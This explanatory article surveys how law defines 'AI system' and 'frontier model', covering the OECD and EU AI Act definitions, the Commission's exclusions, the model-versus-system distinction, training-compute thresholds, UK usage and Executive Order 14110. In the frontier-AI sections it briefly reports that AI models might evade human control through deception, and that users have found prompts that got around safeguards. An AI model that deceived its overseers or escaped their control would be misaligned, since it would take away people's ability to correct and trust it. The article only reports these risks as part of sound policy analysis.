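# Defining "AI system" and "frontier model" in law and regulation

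## What a legal definition of AI has to do

The terms "AI system" and "frontier model" determine what most laws on artificial intelligence cover. The European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. The term can cover a bank's credit-scoring software as well as a chatbot. Frontier models are far rarer. They are foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) at or near the most advanced level of their day, and each law defines that level in its own way. The OECD published its definition in 2019. "Frontier" entered the policy debate in 2023, and legislators in Europe and the United States have argued over both definitions since.

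A legal definition of AI sets the scope of a law. One provision of a statute states that the law applies to AI systems, and another states what "AI system" means. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls the result the law's material scope, as distinct from the people, places and dates it covers. A company whose product falls outside the definition has no duty under that law to test the product or report accidents with it. The ordinary meaning of a term is a poor guide to what the law covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, says that non-lawyers often read each word of a statute in its everyday sense, when many of the words stand in for much longer phrases in a definitions section. If those phrases are unclear, some firms will spend money following rules that do not apply to them, and others will break rules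 they did not know applied.

### Choosing a meaning for a purpose

Philosophers call the deliberate choice of meanings "conceptual engineering". Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) distinguishes several ways of taking a question of the form "what is X?". An inquirer may want to spell out the concept people already have, or to find out which things in the world their use of the word tracks. Haslanger instead asked what purpose the concept should serve, then defined it to serve that purpose. She called this approach "analytical" and later "ameliorative". The resulting definition is partly stipulated, so neither ordinary usage nor empirical research can overrule it, though she thought that anyone who takes over an existing word should preserve its central functions. In *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020), Herman Cappelen describes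 the wider activity as assessing words and concepts, proposing improvements and trying to bring them into use. Someone who finds a concept defective can live with it, abandon it, improve it or replace it for certain purposes.

Legislators choose a statutory definition because they want certain duties to fall on certain people, and matching the dictionary comes second. New meanings also take hold unusually well in law. Cappelen doubts that anyone can control what words mean, and he points out that the US Supreme Court's treatment of corporations as "persons" never changed the ordinary word. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, replies that the shift was too large to alter everyday speech but did change the legal standing of corporations. For a statute, the legal change is what matters. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, attribute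 this kind of success to institutions, because each jurisdiction centralises authority over its legal concepts and legal training teaches lawyers to follow that authority. A parliament can therefore make "AI system" mean more or less what it likes in court, though this does not ensure that the definition is a good one.

### Tests for a legal definition

Schuett derives six requirements from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive, meaning it should not cover cases the law has no reason to regulate. In the EU, this follows from the principle of proportionality, under which EU action may not exceed what its objectives require. It should not be under-inclusive either, meaning it should not miss cases the law has reason to regulate, since the law would then fail to achieve its aims. It should be precise. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a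 statute violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. People without expert knowledge should be able to understand the definition, at least in principle. They should also be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. This rules out the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, because courts could not run one for every dispute. Finally, the definition should be flexible enough to outlast changes in technology. Flexibility and precision often conflict, since a broader description of a technique lasts longer but leaves more cases unclear.

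Schuett then tested a dozen definitions of AI by computer scientists, lawyers and governments against the requirements. Most were over-inclusive, covering even harmless game-playing programs. Some were also under-inclusive. For example, a definition that covers only machines that achieve their goals excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, which is the car a regulator should worry about most. Many definitions also compared machines with human intelligence, which itself has no agreed definition, and others replaced "intelligence" with the equally vague term "goal".

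His alternative is to leave the term "AI" out of the scope provision and name the sources of risk directly. A law can name a technical approach (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). Schuett calls his scoring of these options subjective:

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | The term "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
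|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

### Sources of risk or one common term

The table rests on the argument that "AI" covers systems with nothing in common from a regulator's point of view. A program that predicts protein structures and one that generates fake videos need different rules, so a single word for both will always be too broad. Schuett proposes that legislators combine elements. His example is a law on facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

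He considers the objection that many legal terms are vague and that courts cope with them. He answers that some terms are vaguer than others, and that "AI" is among the vaguest. Leaving the definition to judges would not avoid the problem, because their case law would have to meet the same six requirements. He does not contest the view that judges might do this better than legislators, and attributes disagreement on that point to the difference between common-law and civil-law traditions.

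The proposal's weak point is under-inclusion. As its second row shows, a definition based on any of the sources of risk would miss some systems the law should cover. Combining elements makes this worse because each added condition excludes more systems. Under the facial recognition example, a police force could avoid the law by buying an equally intrusive tool trained without labels.

One reason to prefer a common term is that a list of risky applications covers only what its drafters foresaw, and Schuett himself expects that new applications will almost certainly emerge. A model that can do many different jobs fits such a list badly from the start. The other main reason is that a company selling the same software in several countries benefits from having roughly one test to apply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards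 and policy documents and traced most of their definitions to a few sources, above all the OECD's. This has brought some harmonisation across borders, but Sun and colleagues found that ambiguities in the OECD's texts spread along with the wording.

A law can use both methods. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had a single definition of AI, but in a later revision of his paper, Schuett called the term an "empty shell". He thought the substance lay in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. Under this design, the common term sets an outer boundary, and the heavy duties apply to narrower categories inside it. A broad outer term then does less harm, though every firm near the boundary still has to work out whether the law covers it.

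### Models and systems

A definition also has to cover the right thing, whether that is an AI model or an AI system. A model is the trained mathematical component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is a working product that contains one or more models. For the neural networks that now dominate the field, Sun and colleagues propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On this account, a chatbot's content filter belongs to the system rather than the model. In existing texts, Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which describe a model only by its place in a system.

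The distinction between a model and a system can decide who is held legally responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components of the app had elicited the output. The EU's AI Act likewise gives separate duties to those who provide models and those who provide or deploy systems, so a firm that modifies someone else's model needs to know whether it has changed the model or the system. Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate the model. Its developer controls the training, and a flaw in one model can pass into every product built on it.

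### Who writes the definition

A legislature can write a definition into the statute itself or let an agency define the term by regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares these options in American law. Agencies have more technical expertise than legislators and can amend their rules more easily, while statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to overturn in court. Many regimes use both, with a general definition in the statute and a detailed one that the agency keeps up to date.

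US export controls from the 1990s show why a legal definition of AI needs updating. They defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

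Agencies can be slow, however, because they must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. Courts also defer to agencies less than they once did. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court upheld the rule under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a court would now decide for itself which reading of the statute was better.

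An agency that tried to define a vague phrase such as "frontier model" would run the same risk, unless Congress had expressly told it to define the term. Even an express instruction may be too narrow. If a statute lets an agency adjust only a numerical threshold, the agency cannot switch to a different kind of test when the threshold stops being useful.

### Five kinds of criterion for a frontier model

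The Institute for Law and AI's paper identifies five kinds of criterion that drafters can use, alone or together, in a legal definition.

Risk is the most direct criterion. A definition based on how dangerous a model is can exclude models that are highly capable but demonstrably low-risk. The drawback is that risk is hard to measure. The science of safety evaluation was still at an early stage when the paper appeared, shortly after California's governor vetoed the frontier-AI bill SB 1047 in 2024.

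Capability is an indirect measure of risk, but it is somewhat easier to assess than risk itself. A capability test doesn't depend on what went into the model, so it stays relevant when developers find cheaper ways to reach the same performance. But benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use, measure general-purpose models poorly. Researchers also can't run them until training is over, which makes a capability test a weak basis for regulating development. Schuett marked capabilities as precise, but his example was whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, which has a yes-or-no answer. It is much harder to settle whether a language model performs at a "high level" on dangerous tasks.

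A definition can also depend on what regulators do not yet know about a model. American chemicals law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of substances, and any substance not on it counts as new and faces extra controls. A similar test for AI would update automatically, since models would leave the frontier category as regulators came to understand them. But it would be hard to administer, because someone would have to decide when a model has become familiar or find a measurable proxy for familiarity.

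Deployment context covers who uses a model and how many users it has. It is useful when harm grows with the number of users, and it distinguishes a military tool from a public chatbot. Deployment context alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a model is, so it usually serves as a supporting factor.

That leaves technical inputs, such as the size of the training dataset, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and above all training compute. These are objective, and a developer can estimate them before training starts to find out whether a law will apply. But they are only proxies for what the law is meant to address. As algorithms improve, a developer can train a highly capable model using compute below the legal threshold.

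Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For most language models a simple estimate is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

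Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", but well under half of the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and in SB 1047.

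## "AI system": the OECD and EU definitions, 2019 to 2026

The OECD adopted its first definition in May 2019, in a non-binding recommendation to governments. The recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives, and whose output influences a real or virtual environment. A second sentence added that these systems have varying levels of autonomy. The definition drew on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Sun and colleagues point out that a strict reading of this model excludes a program that only calculates credit scores, because the program cannot act on anything. The OECD's expert group addressed this by letting people fill the missing roles, so a bank employee who refuses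 a loan supplies the action.

### The EU's list of techniques

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act kept the reference to human-defined objectives and added that software counted as an AI system only if its developers had used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules supplied by specialists; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list.

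The list of techniques was easy to apply because developers know which ones they used. Critics objected mainly to the statistical group, which would have covered route planners that search and optimise and spreadsheets that fit trend lines, though few people would call either AI. A list of techniques also goes out of date, and the power to update it would have left firms unsure what the law would cover next. In December 2022, EU governments dropped the annex from their version and limited the definition to systems that infer how to achieve objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 named no techniques and used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives".

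### The OECD's 2023 revision

Both ideas were in the definition that OECD countries agreed in November 2023. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD revised its definition partly to align with the EU's legislation, and the EU then adopted most of the OECD's new wording. An explanatory memorandum followed in March 2024, and the OECD's post about it, *What is AI?*, gives reasons for the main changes.

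The OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" because developers don't always write down a system's objective. A driving program may contain a rule to stop at red lights without stating the rule's purpose, which is to avoid accidents. With a language model trained to imitate human text, the engineers may not know what objectives the training data contain. The OECD still holds that a person starts every development process.

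The revision also added that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. In machine learning, "inference" usually means running a finished model to get an answer. The OECD uses the word more broadly to include the building phase, when a developer derives a model from input such as training data or rules and code that people write.

The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The earlier wording arguably covered it already, since a language model writes by predicting one token after another. The OECD also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, which contrasts more clearly with "virtual".

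Adaptiveness after deployment was also new. A speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice changes after its developer has tested it, so assurances given at launch may not hold later. A regulator would need assurances about every future version of the system, whatever data it might process, and the OECD calls this considerably harder than checking a system that stays the same. Automated tests built into the adaptation process can help somewhat.

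### Article 3(1) of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1). Set beside the two OECD texts, it differs from the later one only on autonomy and adaptiveness:

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Same | Same |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | As OECD 2023 |
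| What it does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | As OECD 2023 |
| Examples of output | None beyond those three | Adds content | As OECD 2023 |
| Environment influenced | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
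| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | Systems "may exhibit" it |

The OECD's 2023 text mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. The EU moved both into the definition itself. It returned to the OECD's 2019 phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which makes some autonomy a condition, but kept adaptiveness optional by saying that a system "may" exhibit it.

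The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. A system need not show all of them throughout its life, since some may be present only during development and others only in use. Most of the elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers any computation, even on quantum or biological hardware. Objectives can be implicit, the list of outputs is open-ended, and the environment can be a flow of data. Autonomy is required, but a system that relies on a person to type in the data still meets this condition if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly in advance.

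Inference therefore has to separate AI from other software. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages in the Act's preamble, calls it a key characteristic of AI systems. The recital names two kinds of technique that enable it, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These are the first two groups in the abandoned annex, so part of that list survives, but only as a guide to interpretation, without the force of an article. The recital also excludes "simpler traditional software" and systems based on rules defined solely by people.

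### What the Commission excluded

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, together with the Act's ban on certain AI practices. Four days later, the Commission published the guidelines, which explain the definition's elements and list four kinds of software that fall outside it. The Commission accepts that some of this software can infer "in a narrow manner".

Of the four exclusions, basic data processing is the easiest to justify. A database that finds last month's customers, or a dashboard that charts sales by region, follows fixed instructions and neither learns nor reasons. The Commission also excluded classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer quickly. Its example is a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula, without having learned from data.

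Simple prediction systems are excluded because a basic statistical rule performs just as well. One example is a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, even though it may technically count as machine learning.

The last exclusion, for systems that improve mathematical optimisation, is the hardest to follow. It covers machine learning that speeds up an established calculation, such as by approximating the physics of clouds in a weather forecast or helping a satellite operator allocate bandwidth. The European Commission reasons that such systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that long-established use may indicate this. Their automatic adjustments make a computation more efficient without changing how the system makes decisions. In the same passage, the Commission gives linear and logistic regression as examples of established methods.

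### A credit score and a calculator

Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, to predict whether a borrower will default. It feeds in records of past loans, and an algorithm finds the weights that make the recorded defaults and repayments most probable. With invented numbers, the result might be:

z = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.1 × years in current job

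probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job, z is −0.8 and the probability of default is about 31%. The bank refuses anyone above 25%.

A second bank uses a calculator. Its managers have decided that each missed payment adds two points, every two years in a job subtract one, and a total of two or more means refusal. The same applicant scores 4 − 2 = 2, so this bank refuses the loan too.

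Both programs run on machines, work without human help once the data are entered, have an objective and produce a decision that affects someone. Recital 12 excludes the calculator because people chose its numbers, but an algorithm derived the regression's weights from data, which is inference as the OECD and the EU use the word.

The regression is an AI system under the wording of Article 3(1) and the recital, but the Commission's guidelines make this doubtful. On the day they appeared, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), interpreted the same passage as excluding regression only where it serves to improve optimisation. On this reading, a model that helps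 decide who receives public benefits stays inside the definition, because fitting it adjusts how decisions are made. This reading is better because it follows the Commission's distinction between speeding up computation and changing decisions. It also fits the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, a task for which lenders have relied on logistic regression for decades.

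### Do the exclusions follow from the text?

Even on that reading, ICCL found no basis in the Act for parts of the guidelines. Under recital 12, inference goes beyond basic data processing when it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of the three is enough. A system that learns from data therefore can't be basic data processing, yet the Commission classified some such systems that way. Article 3(1) doesn't mention how long a technique has been in use or how well it performs.

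The law firm Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* adds that many AI tools only solve optimisation problems, and that the exclusion of weather modelling seems to depend on the software's purpose, although the definition concerns what the software is. The firm doubts that autonomy narrows the definition, since a word processor also runs without its maker stepping in. The phrase "logic-based" doesn't help much either, because every computer program uses logic.

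Chess programs illustrate the difficulty. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that can make something an AI system, but it excludes a chess program that works by search. The OECD uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, to illustrate how a symbolic AI system can show intelligence by reasoning about future moves. Deep Blue relied on search and a scoring formula, so the OECD's example of AI looks very similar to the program the Commission excludes.

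In the Commission's defence, recital 12 requires the definition to exclude simpler traditional software, and someone had to say which software that covers. The Commission also warned against applying the definition mechanically and said that no list could settle every case. Linklaters accepts that some grey area was inevitable and suggests it may not matter much, because the software behind the Act's heavily regulated uses will often be sophisticated enough to count as AI under any reading. The Commission likewise expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

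That answer works for weather models and chess programs but is weaker for credit and benefits decisions, where simple statistical methods are common and the consequences for individuals are serious. The OECD observed that a simple system can still carry risk, and that its simplicity only makes assurance easier.

### Amendments and court cases

The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025, keeping the passages that ICCL had criticised. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidance on which AI systems are high-risk and consulted on it until 23 June. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect regulators to give this guidance weight, although it is not strictly binding either. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification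 of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists the definition of an AI system among the points the draft clarifies.

The EU also amended the Act in 2026, through a package known as the digital omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) but narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Legislators thought the old wording could cover too many systems. Software used only for convenience or to improve performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

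The Sofia District Court has referred two cases involving the Act to the Court of Justice. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believes they are the first in any EU court to invoke its substantive provisions. In neither case did the Bulgarian court ask directly what Article 3(1) means. One is a dispute between a mobile phone company and a customer over automatically generated bills. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, several of them about a customer's right to learn how an algorithm produced an invoice. The court did not ask whether the billing software was an AI system, although software that only applied a fixed tariff would not be one.

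The other case, which comes closer, arose from a dispute between two insurers. An expert witness used software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian court asked whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The first half of that phrase is wider than Article 3(1), which also requires inference. But the EU court may never reach this point. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which listed the case as pending in August 2026, notes that the relevant high-risk category covers AI used by or for a judicial authority, and an expert witness is not one.

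### Where the model ends

Although the AI Act regulates models and systems separately, it never defines "AI model" on its own. Recital 97 explains only that a model is an essential component of an AI system and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Commission left the difference between models and systems out of its guidelines on AI systems.

Sun and colleagues trace the confusion to the OECD. In 2019 its experts described a model as a representation of the system's environment, distinct from the "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs. A 2022 OECD framework merged the two. The 2024 memorandum used "model" in at least five ways, including to mean a representation of something, a component that makes inferences, and any function from inputs to outputs. The OECD acknowledges that interpretations of the word differ. Such ambiguity does little harm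 in a non-binding recommendation, but it becomes a problem once a statute attaches duties to the term.

To find out how others use "AI model" and "AI system", the researchers searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a term such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of either phrase or a synonym. They kept 37 of the 896 papers they found, and collected official documents by hand. They then drew three criteria from the OECD's memorandum for deciding what belongs to the model. Part of a product does if it is a core component needed for inference, its parameters change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment.

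Under these criteria, a chatbot's model includes its trained weights and any adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model to specialise it. It excludes the user's prompt, the provider's standing instructions, the setting for output randomness, and any database the chatbot retrieves documents from, because none of these consists of trained parameters. The researchers simplified the test to trained parameters, then added the architecture because parameters cannot compute anything without it. Several trained parts form a single model if they work together on one inference and cannot be used for it separately.

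Under this proposal, a firm changes the system when it connects a chatbot to its own documents, and changes the model when it retrains the weights. Filters generally belong to the system, although the researchers' table shows that a filter with trained parameters can sometimes be part of the model. Their test for a single model helps settle such cases, because it treats a filter that can work on its own as a second model inside the same system.

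The proposal does not settle how much retraining creates a new model, whose provider must then meet the Act's obligations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use one-third of the original training compute as an indicative threshold. Sun and colleagues doubt that compute is the right measure, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while a much larger amount may change little. They also limit the definition to neural networks and leave open whether the tools an AI agent uses are part of the system.

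A settlement over Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, restricted access to the company's database of faceprints but not to the recognition algorithm, which Clearview could keep selling in the United States without the database. European, Canadian and Australian authorities did not separate the two. They held that the faceprints were biometric data linked to identifiable people. A definition of "model" would make clear which part of the product an order covers, but it can't settle which approach is right under privacy law.

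### Adoption beyond the EU

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, copied the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word into its convention on AI. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI also follows the OECD's revised wording closely.

The US federal definition, in section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, dates from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and builds on the OECD's 2019 text. The objectives are still human-defined, and the listed outputs are predictions, recommendations or decisions, but not content. A chatbot fits if generating text counts as prediction, but that isn't stated in the statute.

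The federal text also describes AI systems as perceiving environments, turning those perceptions into models "in an automated manner" and using the models to formulate options. The OECD's experts had written in 2019 that the models could be built manually or automatically. Congress kept only the automatic method, so an expert system with hand-written rules has a weaker claim to be AI under US federal law than under EU law. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in Congress on the most advanced AI models, reuses this definition.

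## "Frontier AI" and the first compute thresholds, 2023 and 2024

None of the definitions of "AI system" singles out the most advanced models. In 2023 researchers and governments wanted a term that did, and most settled on "frontier AI". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post that traces the phrase through news and academic databases, found the first clear uses in 2018. Several were in Chinese news reports, where it meant little more than cutting-edge research. In July 2023 a white paper linked the term to danger.

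### A definition based on danger

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. Their examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

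The definition uses the word "could" so that safety duties would begin before anyone knew whether a new model was dangerous. The paper did not consider any model then in use to have reached this level. The term "foundation model" excludes specialised programs, even very dangerous ones such as a program that designs toxic compounds. The paper expected more targeted laws to deal with these, because whoever builds such a program intends the harm or can at least foresee it.

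Anderljung and colleagues identified three regulatory problems. The first, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Users also find new abilities after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step. Some researchers think the sudden jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about all-or-nothing results, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict them.

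The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is deployed. Users had repeatedly found prompts that got around the safeguards. The "proliferation problem" is that capabilities spread quickly. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost very little. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMa model in February 2023, users posted the weights on public websites within a week. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMa to imitate ChatGPT.

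These problems explain why "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed regulating the model itself, from development onwards. Rules for hospitals or power stations would not reach a criminal with a downloaded copy. But developers would then need to know before training whether the law will cover the result, and no test could establish that a planned model would be dangerous. The paper admitted that its definition was too imprecise for a statute. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which would avoid the need to judge danger first.

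An appendix described ways to make the definition precise. A regulator could compare each planned model with the most capable one already shown to be safe, but a better algorithm or dataset might make the new model riskier in ways that are hard to see beforehand. A simpler option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. The appendix suggested lowering this threshold by formula as algorithms improve, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Someone could still exploit a loophole by publishing a model just below the threshold and letting others train it further. A possible remedy was a set of minimal rules on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

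### The UK's relative definition

The British government used this danger-based meaning at first. In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new term in almost the same words as Anderljung and colleagues. By October it had dropped danger from the definition. Its discussion paper *Frontier AI*, written for the international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition excludes specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

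Suppose a company releases a model in January that no rival can beat and that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. By December, several competitors have clearly better models, but anyone who downloaded the January model can still run it and get the same help. Anderljung and colleagues would still call it a frontier model. Under the British definition it no longer is one, because it doesn't match the best models. Conversely, a model that leads the world but has no dangerous abilities is "frontier" only under the British definition.

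A relative definition suited a summit about what the next models might do. In a statute, it would release a company from its duties once a competitor overtook it. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* expected open-source models to keep improving behind the frontier, so they could become dangerous without meeting the definition. Models can also leave the danger-based category, but only for reasons related to risk, such as better defences against their capabilities.

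British usage still defines the frontier relative to other models of the time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) takes a nearly identical definition from the government's papers for the Seoul summit of May 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers language models released since 2022 that represent "the frontier of AI capability". It seems to include models that were advanced for their time, even if newer ones have since overtaken them. No UK statute appears to define "frontier AI". Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists only three US states and the EU as having statutes on the most capable models.

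### Objections to the word

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) urged people to reject the term "frontier AI". *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) argues that people have used talk of open frontiers throughout American history to justify seizing land and exploiting others, and that the metaphor could excuse similar conduct by AI companies.

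Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, objected that OpenAI had coined the word "frontier" and that the government had let the industry set an agenda of "mostly imaginary" risks. The uses from 2018 show that he was wrong about the coinage. His complaint about industry influence was better founded, because OpenAI staff helped write the July paper, and later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum.

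Defenders of the word "frontier" answer that no other term conveys that a model is ahead of the rest. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the word for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that policy should not concern only those models. Schuett, who acknowledges Helfrich's criticism, observes that "general-purpose AI" stresses how many things a model can do, while "foundation model" stresses its role as a base for other products.

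The choice of word has little effect on who has legal duties, because a statute can attach the same definition to any label. The critics have a stronger case that the word affects which issues reach the policy agenda. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a terminology review from the Institute for Law and AI, holds that such terms can shape policy agendas as well as the enforceability of laws. American drafters mostly avoided the issue by giving the regulated category a plainer name.

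### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its term was "dual-use foundation model", and the text in the Federal Register (2023) contains both a description of such models and a numerical test to use in the meantime. The description has several conditions, and a model must meet all of them:

| Condition | Effect |
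|---|---|
| Trained on broad data and applicable in a wide range of contexts | Leaves out specialised models |
| "Generally uses self-supervision" | Points to models that learn by predicting parts of their own data, without human labels |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | Leaves out small models, however capable |
| Performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so | Makes danger the central test, and includes models that become dangerous after a little further training |

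Under a closing sentence, safeguards do not affect whether a model falls in the category, so a company could not exempt its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

The order gives three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had used almost the same phrase three months earlier. The order also includes all of their four examples except disinformation, so its drafters had very probably read the paper.

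A company cannot be sure from phrases such as "high levels of performance" and "easily modified" whether its model is covered. The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting duties applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including both kinds of operation prevented developers from avoiding the duties by training with integers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

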